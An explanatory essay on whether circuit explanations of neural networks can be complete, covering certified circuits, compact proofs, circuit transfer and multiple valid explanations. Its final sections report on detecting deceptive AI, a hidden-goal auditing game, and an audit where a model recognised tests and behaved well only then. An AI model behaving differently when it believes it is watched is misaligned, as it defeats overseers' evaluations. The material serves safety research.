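Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs and a range of ablation values together can make faithfulness monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful. This holds as long as the ablation values include every value that the components take on the certified inputs. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its ablation value with its real value, which the proof for the smaller circuit already covered. A single pass therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit.

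Any mixture of component values from different inputs must also be possible for some single input. This condition may be difficult to meet. For example, two neurons that always agree break it, because no input gives one a high value and the other a low value.

With monotonicity, the researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set, so the smallest group that meets this condition is no larger than the smallest faithful circuit. If the verifier certifies that group as faithful, it is the smallest circuit. The researchers tried this on the digit network with blocking sets of up to three neurons, which required testing at most 4,991 groups. The method found the smallest circuit in some runs and gave only a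 lower limit on its size in others.

A certified smallest circuit can still be incomplete. In A AND (B OR D), the circuit of A and B is faithful whatever value D takes, and no smaller circuit works, but it omits D, the backup for B. The minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B, D}, so D appears in one of them. These sets correspond to the necessary reasons in the admissions example. Researchers who want completeness could report the minimal blocking sets along with the circuit, although finding all of them takes far more tests than finding one circuit.

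### When understanding makes a proof shorter

The verifier doesn't need anyone to understand the network, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of the network to shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 very small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower limits on their accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to.

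Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with an argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues also count "unexplained dimensions", the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

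| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the account of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer whichever single number fills the remaining positions, it also gives the right answer for any mixture of those numbers. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which makes it about four million times shorter than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof is a worse trade-off, since it is only 16 times shorter than the second and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

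The guarantee falls because the proof has to allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts could have. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation would use averages instead.

Suppose two parts of a model add 1 and 5 to the score of the right answer on some inputs, and 5 and 1 on others, so the total is always 6. A proof that treats each part separately can guarantee only 1 from each, a total of 2, because it has to allow for both parts being at their lowest at once. Knowing that one rises when the other falls recovers the other 4. Gross and colleagues use a similar trick in the third proof. Without it, the guarantee would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%, for about the same number of operations.

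Small errors can also accumulate. The matrix that determines attention is very close to a simple one, and replacing it directly causes little error. But it is the product of several other matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. The errors don't combine this way in the real models, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there isn't one. If so, a proof could be loose even when the explanation includes every part a person could understand.

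More accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Among proofs that simplified the attention matrix, the guarantee was usually higher for models whose matrix was closer to the simplified version, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations found by any other method.

The length of a proof can indicate what an explanation lacks. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying without multiplying out the matrices, apparently because they knew that the attention head copies numbers but not how its weights do so. Still, a good guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is complete. For the network with two identical routes, a proof based on route A alone can guarantee the right answer without describing what route B does.

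Gross and colleagues tried their method only on models much smaller than GPT-2 small, with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs. They suggest handling accumulated errors by estimating how unexplained parts typically behave instead of assuming the worst case. That would probably give more useful numbers but lose the certainty of a proof.

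## Does an explanation that is complete on some inputs hold on others?

The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, and a certified circuit covers every input in a range. Most completeness scores cover much less because they are averages over inputs a researcher chose. An explanation can therefore leave out a component that matters only on rare inputs and still get nearly the same score.

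Suppose one attention head decides the answer on one sentence in 1,000 and does nothing on the rest. Removing it lowers the network's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The effect on the average logit difference can be larger because logit differences have no fixed limits, but it is usually tiny too. If removing the head changes the logit difference on that one sentence from 3.56 in favor of the right name to 3.56 in favor of the wrong one, the average falls by about 0.007, or 0.2%.

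A head that reverses the answer on one sentence in 1,000 probably won't get into the circuit, because many search methods rank components by their average effect. They rank this head below one that changes the logit difference by 0.01 on every sentence. The test may not reveal the omission either. A random sample of 200 test sentences has an 82% chance of containing none on which the head matters, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 sentences. If the researchers write their sentences from templates, the relevant kind may never appear. Knockout tests have the same weakness, because the incompleteness score compares two averages.

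### One task, several mechanisms

A high average can also hide differences in how a network handles different inputs. To show this, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first mixed two tasks. These were addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits on each task and on an equal mixture, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

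| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, so the network seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit found on a mixture of both tasks does well on each, and someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single mechanism. Of its connections, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither.

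Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar (active or passive), the complexity (two people or three) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 others and on related variants of the same task. They counted a failure when the circuit did worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance could explain. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across three models.

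| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only first-object questions would not have revealed this drop.

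The 86 one-way transfers are limited evidence of separate mechanisms, because the total includes any shortfall larger than the noise, however small, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. One-way transfer can also occur because a harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence. Four of them come from the Mary-and-John task, so even the best-studied circuit in this field may apply to only some phrasings of the problem.

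Rai and colleagues propose grouping the inputs before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each input, keeps the connections that carry 99% of the total score, groups inputs that rely on similar connections, and then finds a circuit for each group. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, the method made seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

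Grouping inputs by attribution scores should help with mechanisms that many inputs share, but probably not with very rare ones. Each mixture tested had 1,000 examples, so a mechanism that acts on one input in 1,000 would appear about once, too rarely to form a group. A component that the attribution scores miss also can't influence the grouping.

### Different circuits, the same copying

Two circuits can look different but do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model saw five random words, a sixth, ten more random words and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and searched for a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models. The resulting 75 circuits outranked random sets of connections.

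The circuits differed a great deal in their connections. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency. Some of it presumably comes from OR gates, where the search has to select between interchangeable inputs.

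To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added the connections that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the words those connections came from and by 0.733 on the other words, so the connections that seemed specialised helped almost equally on both. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

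The strict core's measured accuracy depended on which connections the test kept. Pythia-1.4b was right about 12% of the time when only the core's own connections were kept. Accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the more common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of every component in the core. This second test makes an explanation look nearly complete because it restores connections the explanation left out.

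To check that these tests can detect more than one mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

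Even so, a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that every circuit works on every input. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common words, but circuits found on common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and tending to include the connections in the common-word circuits. The experiment could miss a specialised effect smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could miss a component that decides only one input in 1,000.

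These results agree with those of Rai and colleagues on similar tasks. Completing a repeated sequence is nearly the same task as copying the sixth word, and in Rai and colleagues' experiments all nine pairs of circuits for it transferred both ways. The failures to transfer that they found came from changes that could require different steps, such as adding a person to the sentence or asking about a later object. In both papers, the number of shared connections poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

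### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

For a small enough network, researchers can list all the possible circuits instead of running a search that returns only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

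They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count 0.5 as "on" and an AND gate if we count it as "off", and both readings fit the activations perfectly. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

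Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons in the network that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps predict. XOR can be described as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

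As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, apparently because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

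These figures partly reflect a weak requirement, since the researchers tested circuits only for faithfulness, meaning that a circuit had to give the right answers by itself. A circuit with only one of two identical routes would pass, although it is incomplete under knockouts. Requiring completeness would therefore probably rule out many of the 85 circuits. It wouldn't settle whether the neuron in the example is an AND gate or an OR gate, because both interpretations include that neuron and differ in the meaning they assign to it.

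### Can several circuits each be complete?

Méloux and colleagues describe several responses to this problem. The pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, even if other explanations do so equally well. People who think understanding requires a single explanation can set stricter criteria, for example that it account for every internal state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. A third response is to test each explanation in many different ways and trust those that keep passing.

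They think choosing the simplest explanation won't be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account for having one extra node. They also doubt that a unique explanation is always possible. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats each discovered circuit as a sample from a group of interchangeable ones. It recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable result, but it can discard a backup route if each run finds a different one.

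The disagreement matters more when the explanations make different predictions. If one circuit includes a head and another omits it, they make different predictions about whether removing the head will ever matter. An experimenter can test this, and at most one of the predictions is right. But if two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention we care about, we lose little by accepting both.

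The inputs and interventions we can list may not be the ones that matter. An auditor who finds a harmless explanation for a model's behaviour hasn't ruled out a harmful one that fits the same tests but differs on an input nobody tried.

### Showing that something is absent

The hardest use of completeness is to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. An incomplete search can prove that a model has a deceptive circuit by finding one, but it proves little if it finds none.

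In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hoped to solve this by listing every feature in a network. With a full list, a researcher could make statements about all the features, including ones nobody had thought to look for. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so researchers can't get the list just by going through the neurons.

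Elhage and colleagues said that claims about safety need explanations that hold for all the inputs a model normally receives and for unfamiliar ones too, not just for a narrow set. They hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception feature at all, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception, for instance to follow a detective story.

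Completing the list would be hard because some features are extremely rare. Language models contain information about people with little public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A feature that matters that rarely would barely affect an average.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that machine learning usually deals with expected performance over a set of inputs, whereas a claim such as "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, including inputs unlike those in training. Averages are therefore the wrong kind of evidence for such a claim. A complete set of features might offer a way to cover "all model behavior in some sense", but Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. It would also need much better feature dictionaries than the current ones, since a mechanism missing from the dictionary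 could be in the error nodes, which hold whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### Nanda's objection and the replies

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against a view he once held, that looking inside models is a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a deceptive model can tell users whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda objects that this holds tests of behaviour to a higher standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors too, and he points out that there is no known right answer to compare their results with. Proving that deception is absent is especially hard, because researchers can't easily tell whether a search missed something or how much of the model they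 would need to understand, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

Nanda still considers interpretability useful because it can catch things that other methods miss. It therefore belongs in a collection of imperfect defences, along with reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps for it. Nanda's pessimism is about very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and about systems much more intelligent than people. Nanda also accepts that large numbers of advanced AI researchers might change this outlook.

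One reply to the post suggests a way around the problem of proving absence. If people understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain something deceptive. Completeness would then be unnecessary, because the part nobody understands never runs. The explained part would only have to be faithful enough to be useful.

Current explanations are far from good enough for this. Without its error terms, the model that Ameisen and colleagues rebuilt matched the original on only half of the test prompts. Another reply to Nanda estimates that the best existing explanations account for about 20–50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Even the explained part may be less well understood than it seems. The exact strengths of its features could carry information that their labels leave out, and many individually sensible rules could combine in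 unexpected ways.

In the longer discussion of Nanda's post, one commenter proposes understanding a model well enough to build a new one from the interpreted parts, but admits that this won't happen soon. Another argues that safety doesn't require a full list of features. In this commenter's view, a nearly aligned model will tend either to hide its real goals or to help its developers correct them, so we only need to find out whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This is easier, but it works only if the deception we can measure rises and falls with the deception we can't. A model that deceives people only in rare situations would look very similar to an honest one.

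### Is complete understanding still the goal?

Laboratories gave different answers in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in an essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. At present, people discover jailbreaks only by trying them. Blocking them all would require a nearly complete explanation, since a single unexplained route could be enough for a jailbreak to work.

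Google DeepMind's team announced late in 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives several reasons, including superposition, self-repair and persistent errors in feature dictionaries. Models also now do much of their work through long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which makes the computation far more complicated than a single prediction such as "Mary". The team argues that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on specific safety problems and checking whether their methods help, though it doesn't say that others should abandon the old goal. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described reverse-engineering a model to be sure that it contains no deception as a narrow view of how the field can be useful.

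Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao thinks researchers are making good progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model. Part of the evidence comes from language models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights set to zero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable but gives smaller circuits, while larger models improve the trade-off. Smaller circuits make explanations of the chosen tasks easier to read, but they don't by themselves show that those tasks cover everything the model might do.

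A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly for ambitious research, on the grounds that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned the uses of their theories. This is a good reason for some people to keep pursuing complete understanding, but it doesn't justify relying on such understanding when deciding whether a particular model is safe.

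### What partial explanations have found

Partial explanations can reveal hidden behaviour. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, because the autoencoders can suggest possibilities that a researcher wouldn't have thought of. An incomplete list of features was enough for the auditors, as long as it included something connected with the goal.

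The same tools were less impressive on new kinds of input. The DeepMind team expected a classifier built on a few understandable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but found that this was mostly false. They also warn about a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such statements and still miss a model that deceives people without saying so.

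Anthropic's audit of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that results on a chosen set of inputs can be misleading. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

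The researchers understood very little about how the model recognised tests or why it then behaved differently, and they didn't need to. Nanda says the field's work towards near-complete understanding didn't help in this case. But the subtraction only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, so even the 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use.
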